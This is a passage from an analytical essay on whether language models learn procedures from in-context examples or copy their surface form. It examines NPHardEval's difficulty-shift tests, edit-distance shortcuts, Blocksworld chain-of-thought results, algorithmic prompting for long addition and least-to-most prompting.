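The omitted levels cannot explain all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop. By the same calculation, it must have scored at least 0.47 on levels 5 to 10 with same-level examples, but it scored only 0.367 with examples four levels easier. The omitted levels also cannot explain the collapses with examples one level easier, since leaving out level 1 removes only 1/55 of the weight. However, all these scores are noisy. The 2024 version of *NPHardEval* estimates a margin of error of ten percentage points for 100 questions, and the reduced sets have only 50 to 90.

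Researchers could avoid this problem by using the same questions in every prompt, as Tong and colleagues did when they compared ambiguous and unambiguous examples. Even with the same questions, an easier example may also reveal less about the rule.

### Shortcuts in edit distance

The 2024 version of *NPHardEval* analyses an edit distance problem in which a model had to find the fewest edits that turn "ieebi" into "ihahc". The model answered 5 instead of 4. Partway through, it dropped the final letter of the string, then used an extra step to put a letter back. The researchers explain the correct answer by comparing the strings position by position and counting the four places where they differ.

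The number of positions where two strings differ is not always their edit distance. The strings "abcd" and "bcda" differ in all four positions, but deleting the "a" at the front and adding it at the end takes only two edits. In random strings, shifting letters rarely reduces the number of edits, because at least two letters have to line up after the shift. If the letters in the benchmark are random, counting the differences gives the right answer to more than four in five questions at every level. Five three-letter examples would usually be consistent with both this rule and the real one.

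An even cruder rule, always answering with the length of the strings, would score about 0.5, because in about half of the questions at each level no edit can be saved and the length is the correct answer. That is close to GPT-4 Turbo's scores with and without examples, and not far below GPT-3.5 Turbo's best. These scores don't show whether either model used the rule.

Same-level examples also show this usual answer, because their strings are exactly as long as those in the question. A model that copied the most common answer from the examples would get about half of the questions right with same-level examples, about a third with examples one level easier and almost none with examples five levels easier. Yi-34b's scores fall in a similar way as the examples get easier. Answers copied from harder examples would be too large, so copying cannot explain why Yi-34b did nearly as well with examples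 five levels harder as with same-level ones.

### Easy examples for hard exam questions

Some studies outside algorithmic puzzles have found that easy examples work nearly as well as hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave Meta's Llama-2-70b, a 2023 model, eight or ten easy or hard examples and then tested it only on hard questions. Their main measure is the share of the gain from hard examples that easy examples also provide. In the notation used above, it is

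G(easy, hard) / G(hard, hard)

A value of 100% means easy examples help with hard questions as much as hard examples do, and 0% means they are no better than a zero-shot prompt.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard questions | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science, maths and computing | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| Yes/no questions that combine facts | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
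| Mathematical word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and most are very wide. For the yes/no questions, the interval runs from below zero to well above 100%. This is partly because the measure divides by the gain from hard examples, and the ratio is unstable when that gain is small. On the science, maths and computing questions as a whole, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%.

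The word problems come closest to testing whether the models learned a procedure, because harder problems need more steps and the examples showed the working. The estimate of 79% suggests that examples with short solutions help with long problems, but the interval runs from 19% to 139%. Hase and colleagues also cite Fu and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-3 models did better on such problems when the examples had more steps.

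Hase and colleagues found signs that a very large gap in difficulty reduces the benefit. On college-level questions, eighth-grade science examples gave 74% of the gain that college-level examples gave, and third-grade ones gave 57%. Third-grade science is unlikely to have taught the model college physics. They suggest that the examples bring out knowledge and skills the model already had, and do not conclude that it learned entirely new ones. On the word problems, eight worked examples raised overall accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%, an increase far too large for the model to have learned arithmetic from them.

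If easy and hard examples improve a model's performance by similar amounts, *NPHardEval* would count this as evidence that the model had learned the skill from the prompt. However, task recognition, or something close to it, can produce the same result.

Hase and colleagues also tried trivially simple questions as examples, in the same format as the others. Accuracy on hard questions depended on which examples they used, so the examples did more than show the layout of an answer. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in training.

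### Training on one level of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. But they fine-tuned their models, which changes the weights, so their results are about training, not in-context learning.

They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question. If model j has ability θⱼ and question i has difficulty βᵢ, the probability of a right answer is

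1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance. They sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the others. They did this with seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion weights.

Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and with large gaps the trained model sometimes did worse than before training, whether the new questions were easier or harder. On one set of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones. The pattern varied between datasets. Training changed almost nothing on school science, while on mathematical word problems the Qwen models generalised moderately well and the Llama models mostly did not.

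Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies overestimated generalisation partly because they judged difficulty by human standards. School grade and question length had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. The number of solution steps correlated moderately with difficulty on the word problems (0.49) but not on a set of competition problems (−0.08). So the "easy" and "hard" groups in a study like that of Hase and colleagues may overlap a great deal in how hard they are for a model. This is less of a worry for array search or addition, where a longer instance needs more work.

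In a separate experiment, *NPHardEval* fine-tuned Qwen-14b on questions and answers from levels 1 to 10, then tested it on levels 11 to 20. The results were again mixed, as training improved the model's score on larger instances of one task but not another. After five rounds, its score on the larger array searches had risen from 0.464 to 0.831. On finding the shortest path through a network, its score rose from 0.018 to 0.404 at the levels it had trained on but fell from 0.135 to 0.105 at the higher ones.

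### Newer prompting studies

Few recent studies vary the difficulty of the examples in a prompt. Kordi and colleagues compare five earlier studies of difficulty, but only two of them, by Hase and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues (2024), used in-context learning. Yang and colleagues found that hard examples improved models' consistency on similar questions more than easy ones did.

In a newer test, *MedErrBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find and correct mistakes in clinical notes. On the Chinese notes, they compared easy, medium and hard examples, and the levels ranked differently for each of the three models. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro did best with medium examples and worst with hard ones on nearly every measure. DeepSeek-V3 corrected mistakes best after easy examples, though the level made little difference to how well it located them. Google's Gemini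 2.0 Flash did best with hard examples on most measures. Ma and colleagues suggest that the task may have been harder for Gemini and may have required more informative examples.

If the study had tested only one of these models, its ranking could have looked like a general rule about easy or hard examples. The task also depends heavily on medical knowledge, and a harder note may involve a rarer disease rather than more steps of the same procedure. A change in difficulty is easier to interpret when questions of every size need the same procedure and the examples show each step, as in long addition.

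## Does failure at another difficulty show mimicry?

Even with clean scores, it is a big step from "this model did badly when the examples were easier" to "this model was copying". The argument that *NPHardEval* uses to get there has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The same algorithm solves a task at every level of difficulty.
2. A model that had learned the algorithm from the demonstrations would apply it at every level.
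3. This model does worse when the demonstrations are easier or harder than the question.
4. So the model has not learned the algorithm and is copying the pattern of the solutions.

If the premises are true, the model has not learned the algorithm, but it isn't necessarily copying, because there are other ways of failing to learn. The benchmark paper is sometimes more cautious, and its introduction says only that a mimic's performance "may falter" when the difficulty changes.

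### The case for the argument

Researchers usually pick demonstrations that resemble the question, so a model can do well by adapting the most similar solution. Making the question easier or harder than the demonstrations reduces this resemblance while keeping the task the same. This test doesn't require looking inside the model, and researchers can generate new questions of any size, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

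Failure at another difficulty is most convincing as evidence of mimicry when the change in difficulty is small and the examples show the whole procedure. In array search, finding a number's place among six numbers takes the same kinds of steps as finding it among five. A person who had learned the method from lists of five would have no trouble with six, but someone only copying answers might.

It also works better as a judgement of probability than as a proof. Suppose for now that a model must be either a mimic or a learner. After it fails, the odds are

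P(mimic | failure) / P(learner | failure) = [P(mimic) / P(learner)] × [P(failure | mimic) / P(failure | learner)]

How strongly a failure suggests mimicry depends on how often a model that learns well from its examples would also fail. If, for example, mimics failed 90% of the time and learners 10%, a failure would multiply the odds of mimicry by nine. If learners failed 60% of the time, it would multiply them by only 1.5.

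### More than one correct method

Several algorithms can solve edit distance at every size, but some become unworkable on long strings. The standard algorithm fills in a grid. A model could instead list every way of working through the two strings from left to right, keeping, substituting, deleting or inserting a letter at each step, and then pick the way with the fewest edits. There are 63 ways for two three-letter strings and about 250 million for two twelve-letter strings. A model that picked up this method from short examples would have learned a correct algorithm, but it could not finish the longest questions.

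Using the same questions in every prompt doesn't remove this problem, because the size of the examples may affect which method the model picks up. It does help with simple mistakes, which are more likely on long questions regardless of the examples.

### A careful learner can fail

A more serious weakness is the assumption that a good learner would find a rule that works at every level. The examples may not contain enough information to identify one. *NPHardEval* prints GPT-4 Turbo's solution for turning "cef" into "ccb", which replaces the two differing letters one after the other. A learner could reasonably conclude that the task is to count mismatched positions, which gives the right answer here, 2.

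If the same learner is asked for the edit distance from "abcdef" to "bcdefa", it answers 6 because all six positions differ. The true distance is 2, because deleting the "a" at the front and adding an "a" at the end is enough. One edit is not enough, because an insertion or deletion would change the length and a substitution would fix only one of the six mismatches.

The learner's choice is reasonable given the examples. If the letters are random, the two rules give different answers to only about 3% of three-letter questions. All five examples in a prompt would then fit both rules about 85% of the time, and a prompt would need 22 examples to have an even chance of including one that distinguishes the rules. Similarly, in Tong and colleagues' theory, how quickly examples identify the right task depends on the alternative task that is hardest to distinguish from it.

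Adding more examples of the same kind may therefore achieve little. In Tong and colleagues' test that paired countries with sports, the smaller of the two models, Qwen-30B, improved from 18% to 56% as the number of unambiguous examples rose from two to eight, but only from 12% to 16% when the examples were ambiguous.

*NPHardEval*'s zero-shot prompt defines edit distance and names all three operations. If the few-shot prompts kept this definition, it was evidence against mismatch counting. But a right answer would then be weaker evidence of learning from the examples, because the correct rule would have come partly from the instruction.

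Schoolchildren make the same kind of mistake. VanLehn argues in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* that pupils infer their methods from examples. A summary of a related theory, *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, describes a pupil who has learned subtraction only on two-digit numbers. In those problems, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, so the pupil may learn to borrow from the leftmost column. That rule works on every two-digit problem, but on 365 − 109 the pupil would borrow from the hundreds column and get 166 instead of 256.

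### Examples that are enough to find the rule

Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by choosing the examples more carefully. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses sets of examples that nearly all fit two rules, such as "add the same word twice" and "double the number of words". Both rules turn a two-word input into four words, but with a three-word input the first gives five words and the second gives six. Each set includes one example, called the "aha" example, that fits only one of the rules.

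*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this principle. The model plays a text game in which it must defeat a guardian with the right weapon. The weapon depends on the guardian's class and role, and the model has to work out how from records of earlier fights. If the records showed only that a ranger-prophet needs a large red weapon and a captain-chirurgeon a short purple one, nobody could tell whether class determines the size, the colour, both or neither. The records therefore include pairs of guardians that differ in only one respect.

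The researchers then gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, different shares of the examples needed to find the rule. On most of the eight tasks, performance rose until the examples were sufficient and levelled off when the researchers doubled them. This levelling off is better evidence of learning than a gain alone, because the improvement stopped at about the point where more examples added no new information about the rule.

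Zheng and colleagues also calculated how often a player would succeed by picking at random from the weapons or procedures in the examples. If the examples contain four different weapons and the right one is among them, the chance is one in four. On one task, where a guardian's class determines whether its role sets the weapon's size or its colour, the models did best with too few examples and got worse with more. Their scores followed the calculated success rate for copying, so copying is the likelier explanation on that task.

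### Why harder examples may teach more

Missing information can also explain why models often transfer better from hard examples to easy questions than the other way round. A three-digit subtraction with a borrow in the last column shows which column to borrow from, and that is enough to solve two-digit problems as well. A two-digit example can't show this because there is only one column to borrow from. Even a good learner would therefore show the pattern that *NPHardEval* counts as a failure to learn.

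Some training results fit this explanation, though the overall evidence is mixed. Kordi and colleagues cite Pikus and colleagues (2025), who found that training on the hardest examples gave the largest gains and training on easy ones gave very little. However, a model that cannot follow the steps in a hard example cannot use the extra information it contains.

A direct test is to add the missing step to an easy example. Turning "abc" into "bca" takes two edits although all three positions differ, so this example rules out counting mismatched positions. If a model did much better on twelve-letter questions after this example replaced one of the usual easy ones, the usual examples had lacked information. If the model still failed, mimicry would become more likely, though the model might also have misunderstood the new example.

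This explanation accounts for only part of what *NPHardEval* found. A model that counted mismatches would still get most of the long edit-distance questions right, so its score would not fall to zero. In array search, even a list of three numbers shows the whole procedure, so the argument for mimicry is stronger there, unless the lower score comes from unreadable answers.

### Other causes of wrong answers

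A model that counts mismatches has failed to learn edit distance, but it has inferred a procedure and applies it consistently, so it isn't mimicking the solutions.

Research on schoolchildren's arithmetic suggests a way to tell learning an algorithm from copying a pattern. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, reports that pupils' subtraction mistakes often come from "bugs", small misconceptions that repeatedly produce the same kind of error. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) adds that many bugs have a rational basis, meaning that one can plausibly explain how a pupil acquired them. In one of its examples, a pupil follows the correct method but borrows in every column, even when it is unnecessary.

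A wrong answer can be informative if the researcher has worked out beforehand what each mistaken rule would give. Suppose a model has seen three-letter examples, whose answers cannot be above 3, and must now turn "abcdefgh" into "cdefghab". The correct answer is 4, because the shortest way is to delete two letters at the front and add two at the end. A model that counts mismatches will answer 8, while one that repeats an answer from the examples will give 3 or less. An accuracy score would mark both answers wrong without distinguishing them. One question proves little, but a consistent pattern over many such questions would be good evidence of which rule the model is using.

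### Even scores without learning

It is also risky to conclude that a model learned an algorithm from the examples because its scores stay similar when their difficulty changes. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on edit distance at most levels of example difficulty, but it gained almost nothing from the examples.

Even a similar gain at every difficulty level may mean only that the examples prompted the model to use a skill it already had. Lampinen and colleagues point to work in which example problems without solutions substantially improved performance. They agree that for common tasks the problems alone may be enough to elicit the relevant skill, and that answers are necessary only when the task is truly new. If a model gains as much from unsolved problems as from solved ones, it learned nothing measurable from the solutions.

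In a stricter test, relying on knowledge from training would lead to the wrong answer. A researcher could give examples that consistently follow the mismatch rule, including "abcd" to "bcda" with the answer 4, without mentioning edit distance. For "abcdef" to "bcdefa", a model that learned the rule from these examples would answer 6, while one that merely recognised something like edit distance would answer 2. The examples could be short or long, so the test could also include a difficulty shift.

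Lampinen and colleagues also suggest testing whether models can use what they learned more flexibly, for instance by learning a function on whole numbers and then applying it to fractions or letters. They report that models can do this in simple cases. Success would be hard to explain as copying the surface of the examples, but a model that fails might still have learned the function, because extending it by analogy to new kinds of input is also difficult.

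### How people learn from examples

It would help to know whether people meet the standard that a learner "should" do equally well with examples of any difficulty. The studies of human learning below do not test this directly, because none of them varied the gap in difficulty between examples and question as *NPHardEval* did, but they do show how often people fail to find a rule from correct examples.

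*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) tested 389 people on 100 rules for transforming lists of numbers. On each trial, a participant saw a list, typed in a prediction and then saw the correct output. Nearly everyone learned one rule within three examples. It repeats every number, so that 9, 2 becomes 9, 9, 2, 2. About half of the participants never learned another rule, which outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers.

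Accuracy averaged 52% across the rules and ranged from 4% to 87%. Within eight trials, 99 of the 100 rules had been learned by at least one person, but only two had been learned by everyone. The researchers counted a rule as learned only if a participant answered every later trial correctly. Guessing can't explain the successes, since the researchers put the chance of guessing an output at about 1 in 10³⁰. Programming experience made little difference. Participants with none averaged 49%, and those with substantial experience averaged 53%. OpenAI's Codex learned about as many rules as people at the 25th percentile.

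The order of the examples matters too, and it can lead people to answer by one rule after seeing enough evidence for another. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people saw members of an unknown set of numbers. After 30, 31 and 33, people tended to think of numbers around 30, and they kept to that idea even when the next numbers, 24, 21, 36 and 39, were all multiples of three. When 31 came near the end instead, they settled on multiples of three and ignored it. The order had a stronger effect when people also had to remember other numbers.

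Some human failures probably involve copying. Holyoak, in *Transfer in Problem Solving as a Function of the Procedural Variety of Training Examples*, suggests that class examples often teach students a series of operations but not what the operations are for, which would make homework difficult. Reed and Bolstad (1991), in *Use of Examples and Procedures in Problem Solving*, gave students a simple example, a set of general procedures or both before asking them to set up equations. Language models could be tested in a similar way. If a model fails after easy examples but succeeds when the prompt also states the rule, the examples alone had not led it to the rule.

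Zheng and colleagues provide the closest comparison between people and recent models. Seven people played the game under the same conditions as six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash. People beat the strongest model by 13% on average in completing tasks efficiently and by 30% in stating the rule. People who missed the rule generally played badly, but some models that could hardly state it still played better than people in the same position. The correlation between stating the rule and playing well was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models, so performance was a more reliable sign of having found the rule in people than in models. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study included only seven people and none of the largest 2026 models.

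A fair human baseline for *NPHardEval* would give people the same prompts, with five short examples before a long question. If people also did worse after easy examples, a similar drop in a model's performance would be weak evidence of mimicry. The drop would be stronger evidence if the easy examples hardly affected people's performance.

### Result patterns and their controls

The table assumes that every prompt uses the same questions and that the zero-shot prompt explains both the task and the answer format.

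| Result | Compatible with | Control that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Similar gain from examples of every difficulty | The model learned the procedure, or the examples reminded it of a skill it already had | Use an invented operation, or examples whose rule conflicts with the familiar task |
| Similar scores at every difficulty, but no gain | The model ignores the examples, cannot use them, or already scores near the maximum | Use questions with room for improvement, then change the rule in the examples and see whether the answers change |
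| Gain from harder examples but not easier ones | The model copies parts of longer solutions, or the easy examples leave out a necessary step | Add easy examples that contain the missing step |
| Gain from easier examples but not harder ones | The model cannot follow long solutions, or the harder examples contain more mistakes | Check every solution, then present the hard examples in simpler steps |
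| Gain only from examples of the same difficulty | The model copies the form or the usual answer, or has inferred a rule that works only at that size | Use questions on which copying, the mistaken rule and the correct rule give different answers |

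## Do worked steps carry over to larger problems?

Worked steps can carry over to much larger problems, but whether they do depends heavily on how much they leave the model to work out and on what it could already do. They should give a model its best chance of learning an algorithm, because they show the procedure as well as the results. Yet the results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict. In one, models given worked examples of stacking two or three blocks did worse as the stacks got taller. In the other, a model given three short worked additions solved sums with answers of up to 19 digits almost perfectly.

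### Stacking blocks

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tests language models on Blocksworld, a standard problem in automated planning. The model reads a description of some blocks and has to list the actions that put them into a required arrangement. It can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top. A program checks the whole plan, so one illegal action makes the answer wrong.

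For much of the study, they used only the easiest kind of problem, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The bottom block stays where it is and each of the others must be picked up and placed, so a stack of three blocks takes 4 actions and a stack of twenty takes 38. The test problems had goal stacks of 3 to 20 blocks, while the demonstrations written for this kind of problem had only two and three.

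The researchers wrote several kinds of worked demonstration, from general to very specific:

- The most general kind lists the position of every block before and after each action and explains why the action is allowed. The same format would suit any planning problem.
- The "universal algorithm" puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. It solves any Blocksworld problem, in at most twice the necessary number of actions.
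- The stacking prompt leaves out the first half of that algorithm. It finds the block that belongs at the bottom and adds the others one by one.
- The narrowest prompt works only for stacks in alphabetical order.

The table gives the percentage of 261 single-stack problems that each model solved. It leaves out the alphabetical prompt, which does not apply to most of these problems.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
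|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| No examples, but "let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Answer-only stacking examples | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Positions before and after each action | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns and did not learn a general procedure. Their reasons are that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near the 59.3% and that accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew.

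The table doesn't support the first reason very well. The universal algorithm raised GPT-4's score to 51.3%, although it applies to every Blocksworld problem, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the specialised stacking prompt. The most general demonstrations did fail, but they contain no algorithm, because they show only why each action is legal and not how to choose the next one.

GPT-4 must have used the steps on stacks much taller than those in the demonstrations. There are only six ways to stack three blocks, so the 261 problems could be six of that size and 15 of each size from 4 to 20 blocks. If the researchers built the set this way, only six problems had a stack as small as the ones GPT-4 had seen, yet it solved about 155 of the 261. A model that built every stack of up to 13 blocks and none of the taller ones would score almost the same.

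The researchers also sampled five plans for each problem and took the most common one. With the stacking prompt, this lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 40.6% to 24.5%. In most cases all five plans were different, so there was no most common plan.

### Coin flips, last letters and nested sums

Stechly and colleagues then ran similar tests with GPT-4 Turbo on three simpler tasks. The demonstrations were again short, with one to three people, words or operations, depending on the task.

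In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, each person in a list either flips it or leaves it alone, and the question is whether it is still heads up. The worked demonstrations reach the answer by counting the flips and checking whether the number is odd or even. The model made no mistakes with up to four people and only occasional ones with longer lists. Its accuracy first fell below 90% with 31 people, about ten times as many as in the longest demonstration.

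In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of a list of words, so "Craig Alice" gives "ge". Accuracy dropped quickly as the lists grew from 1 to 20 words, until the worked demonstrations were no better than asking for the answer directly. Accuracy declined similarly in the arithmetic task, where the model simplified nested expressions such as 6 / (7 − (5)), even though it could do every single-digit operation correctly when given each one separately.

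These look like one success and two failures at learning from demonstrations. But the average scores suggest that the demonstrations taught the model little in the coin-flip and last-letter tasks:

| Task | No examples | No examples, "step by step" | Worked demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Last letters | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| Nested arithmetic | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
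| Nested arithmetic, with a hint | 45.6% | 42.8% | 69.3% |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step raised its score on coin flips to 95.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Demonstrations added only three points, so the model could evidently already count flips and only needed to write out its working. On the last-letters task, demonstrations added nothing to the step-by-step instruction. The decline on long lists therefore shows how well the model could carry out a procedure it already had, and is weak evidence about whether it can learn one from a prompt.

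The demonstrations clearly helped only in the last row, where the prompt also mentioned that every intermediate result is a single digit.

On long last-letter questions, the worked demonstrations still brought the model's answers closer to the correct ones, measured by edit distance. The answers contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as evidence that the demonstrations changed only the form of the output. That seems too strong, because to write the right letters the model had to find the last letter of each word, which is half of the procedure. If it had copied only the form of the solutions, its answers would have been about the right length but contained the wrong letters.

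### Spelling out every step of an addition

Zhou, Nova and colleagues, whose addition formats appeared at the start, got much better results in 2022 with an older model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Their prompt contained three sums with answers of up to five digits, and they tested the model on sums with answers of 2 to 19 digits. The written-out steps for longer answers did not fit within the model's 8,000-token limit.

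They call their method algorithmic prompting. The demonstrations write out everything that happens in each column, including things that a person would do without thinking. In a simplified notation, the first step of 47 + 85 would look like this:

```
still to add:    [4, 7] and [8, 5]
last digits:     7 and 5        carry: 0
sum:             7 + 5 + 0 = 12
digit to write:  12 is at least 10, so 12 − 10 = 2
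new carry:       (12 − 2) / 10 = 1
answer so far:   [2]
still to add:    [4] and [8]
```

The next step starts from the last three lines and does the same again. It adds 4, 8 and the carry to get 13, writes 3 and carries 1. Only the carry is left, so the answer is 132. Each step contains everything needed for the next, so the model doesn't have to go back to the original sum. It also doesn't have to work out which column it has reached, because it always takes the last digit of each list.

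With this prompt, the model still got 90.5% of sums with 19-digit answers right, compared with 9.5% after answer-only demonstrations. The paper's error counts imply that the model solved about 96% of sums across all lengths. Accuracy fell with length when the prompt used ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations or described column addition in words without examples. So the detailed demonstrations did more than identify the task.

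The researchers also removed detail to test how much it mattered. The shortest column format, which records the digits and carries without showing how they are calculated, did extremely badly, even though every step in it is correct. Adding those calculations improved accuracy a great deal. In the full prompt, leaving out the equation for the carry lowered accuracy, and so did making the model find a digit by its position instead of always taking the last one.

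Prompt length alone does not explain the benefit. In a test that mixed addition and subtraction, filling the same number of tokens with answer-only examples did not improve accuracy.

The method also worked on other tasks, though less evenly:

| Task | Longest demonstration | Question | Algorithmic prompt | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
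| Subtraction | 5 digits | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 6 digits | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 8 digits | 20 digits | 95.0% | 50.0% |

For the three arithmetic tasks, length means the length of the answer. The multiplication result provides little evidence about length generalisation, because the questions were only one digit longer than the longest demonstration. The parity task is to decide whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, which is the coin-flip task without the story. Parity accuracy was still around 80% on lists of 30 digits, nearly four times the length of the longest demonstration.

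The prompt gave code-davinci-002 a method of adding that stayed reliable on long numbers, which the model did not use when the examples showed only the answers. Its training data certainly included addition, so the prompt did not teach it what addition is. The model still acquired a procedure from the prompt, though one made of parts it had already learned in training.

The model also relied on what the words in the steps normally mean. Accuracy fell slightly when the researchers cut the demonstrations down to symbols and a few keywords, such as "Len" for the length of a list. It fell further when they replaced the keywords with meaningless codes, and a good deal when they used misleading ones, such as "Min" for a step that takes the maximum. Changing the keywords would not have affected a model that worked out the rule purely from the numbers.

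### Earlier tests of length

Anil, Wu and colleagues had earlier compared prompting with fine-tuning in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022). They fine-tuned versions of Google's LaMDA with 244 million to 64 billion weights on parity, using lists of 10 to 21 digits, and tested them on lists of up to 40. The models did almost perfectly at the lengths in the training data and much worse at others. Larger models did no better, and models trained on written-out steps had the same weakness.

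The researchers traced some of these failures to a shortcut. They fixed the list length at 30 and trained models on lists with 10 to 20 ones. The models scored 100% on these lists but did no better than guessing on lists with fewer or more ones. This suggests that they had learned a separate answer for each total, such as "even" for 14, and had no way to handle a total outside the training range, such as 24.

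Prompting worked better than fine-tuning. The researchers gave a 128-billion-weight version of LaMDA a few worked coin-flip examples that recorded the state of the coin after each person. The examples involved only a few people, but the model could write out solutions for 20 people with accuracy well above chance. Anil and colleagues conclude that some skills are better learned from a prompt than by fine-tuning, even with unlimited training data.

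They describe what the model did as "variable length template matching", meaning that it extended the pattern of a short solution. The pattern here is to go through the people in order and turn the coin over whenever someone flips it, which is the correct algorithm. Extending this pattern is mimicry only if the model repeats the wording without updating the coin correctly.

The same model did poorly on the second task, following short programs that set variables to true or false. To evaluate a line such as "k = k and l", the model needs the current values of both k and l, and either may have been set many lines earlier. In the coin-flip task, it needs only the value from the previous step.

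Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed how the model works through a long problem. They tested code-davinci-002 on the last-letter task, using demonstrations with lists of two and three words. A chain-of-thought demonstration finds each word's last letter and joins them all at the end. In least-to-most prompting, the model first splits the list into shorter ones ("think", then "think, machine", then "think, machine, learning") and solves them in order, building each answer on the one before. Since "think, machine" gives "ke" and "learning" ends in "g", the full list gives "keg".

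| Words in the list | Answer-only demonstrations | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 0% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

More demonstrations of the ordinary kind helped only a little. With eight of them, chain-of-thought accuracy on 12-word lists rose from 31.8% to 38.4%.

One reason for the improvement is that least-to-most prompting narrows the gap in difficulty between the solved examples in the prompt and the next problem. The researchers sent the model each part of the problem as a separate request and added its earlier answers to the prompt. When it reached the 12-word list, the prompt already contained its solution for 11 words. At each stage, the model had to go only one word beyond the longest list solved in the prompt. Splitting itself did carry over to much longer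 problems. A related model, text-davinci-002, split lists of up to 12 words without error after seeing examples with two and three words.

Most of the remaining errors in least-to-most prompting came from joining the letters, and the model rarely picked the wrong last letter. In one case it added "w" to "dte" and still wrote "dte". This pattern resembles what Stechly and colleagues saw in GPT-4 Turbo's answers. It is more consistent with a model that follows the procedure but makes slips than with one that copies the form of the solutions.

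Least-to-most prompting made an even larger difference on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. On the part that requires long action sequences, accuracy was 99.7%, compared with 16.2% for chain of thought. The researchers had chosen 14 demonstrations that covered all the commands, so the model had to infer little about what they meant.

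The benefit was much smaller on mathematical word problems. After one demonstration with two steps, accuracy on problems with five or more steps was 45.2%, compared with 39.1% for chain of thought. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues report that when someone correctly split up the failed problems by hand, the model could solve nearly all of them. Unlike a word list, which can always be split in the same way, each word problem needs its own plan, and a two-step example doesn't show how to find one.

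### Why the results differ

All of these studies kept the demonstrations fixed and made the questions larger, so a fall in accuracy may only reflect the harder questions. High accuracy is easier to interpret when the model can't answer the long questions without the demonstrations. So the addition result supports the claim that steps can carry over more strongly than the Blocksworld result counts against it.

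Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from what the steps leave out. The addition prompts include every intermediate result. The Blocksworld stacking prompt is also long, but it describes its hardest step, finding the bottom block, in words. It checks each block against the goal and states whether that block has to be on top of another. The goal has only two conditions with three blocks but nineteen with twenty, and the model has to search them again for each block without writing the search down.

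This search may be unnecessary. In the stacking examples that Stechly and colleagues print, the goal lists its conditions from the bottom of the stack up, as in "A on C, B on A". A model could take the conditions in order and place the first block named in each on the second. If all the goals have this order, the worked steps made the problem harder than necessary.

The alphabetical prompt requires no such search. Stechly and colleagues found that chain of thought made a meaningful difference only on the narrowest kinds of problem. They attribute this to pattern matching, since the model only has to stack the next letter each time. But the alphabetical prompt is narrower and also requires no search, so we can't tell from this result which difference matters. A better test would keep the general stacking problem and write the steps as the addition prompts do, listing after every action the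 conditions still to be met. If GPT-4 could then build stacks of twenty blocks, that would mean the original steps had left too much out.

Several other results suggest that models often struggle to find the right item. The model did worse at addition when it had to pick out digits by position. Anil and colleagues numbered every step in their coin-flip examples, which may have helped the model keep its place. In a variant of the last-letter task, Stechly and colleagues asked for the first letter of word one, the second letter of word two and so on. Worked demonstrations raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 1.8% to only 26.0%.

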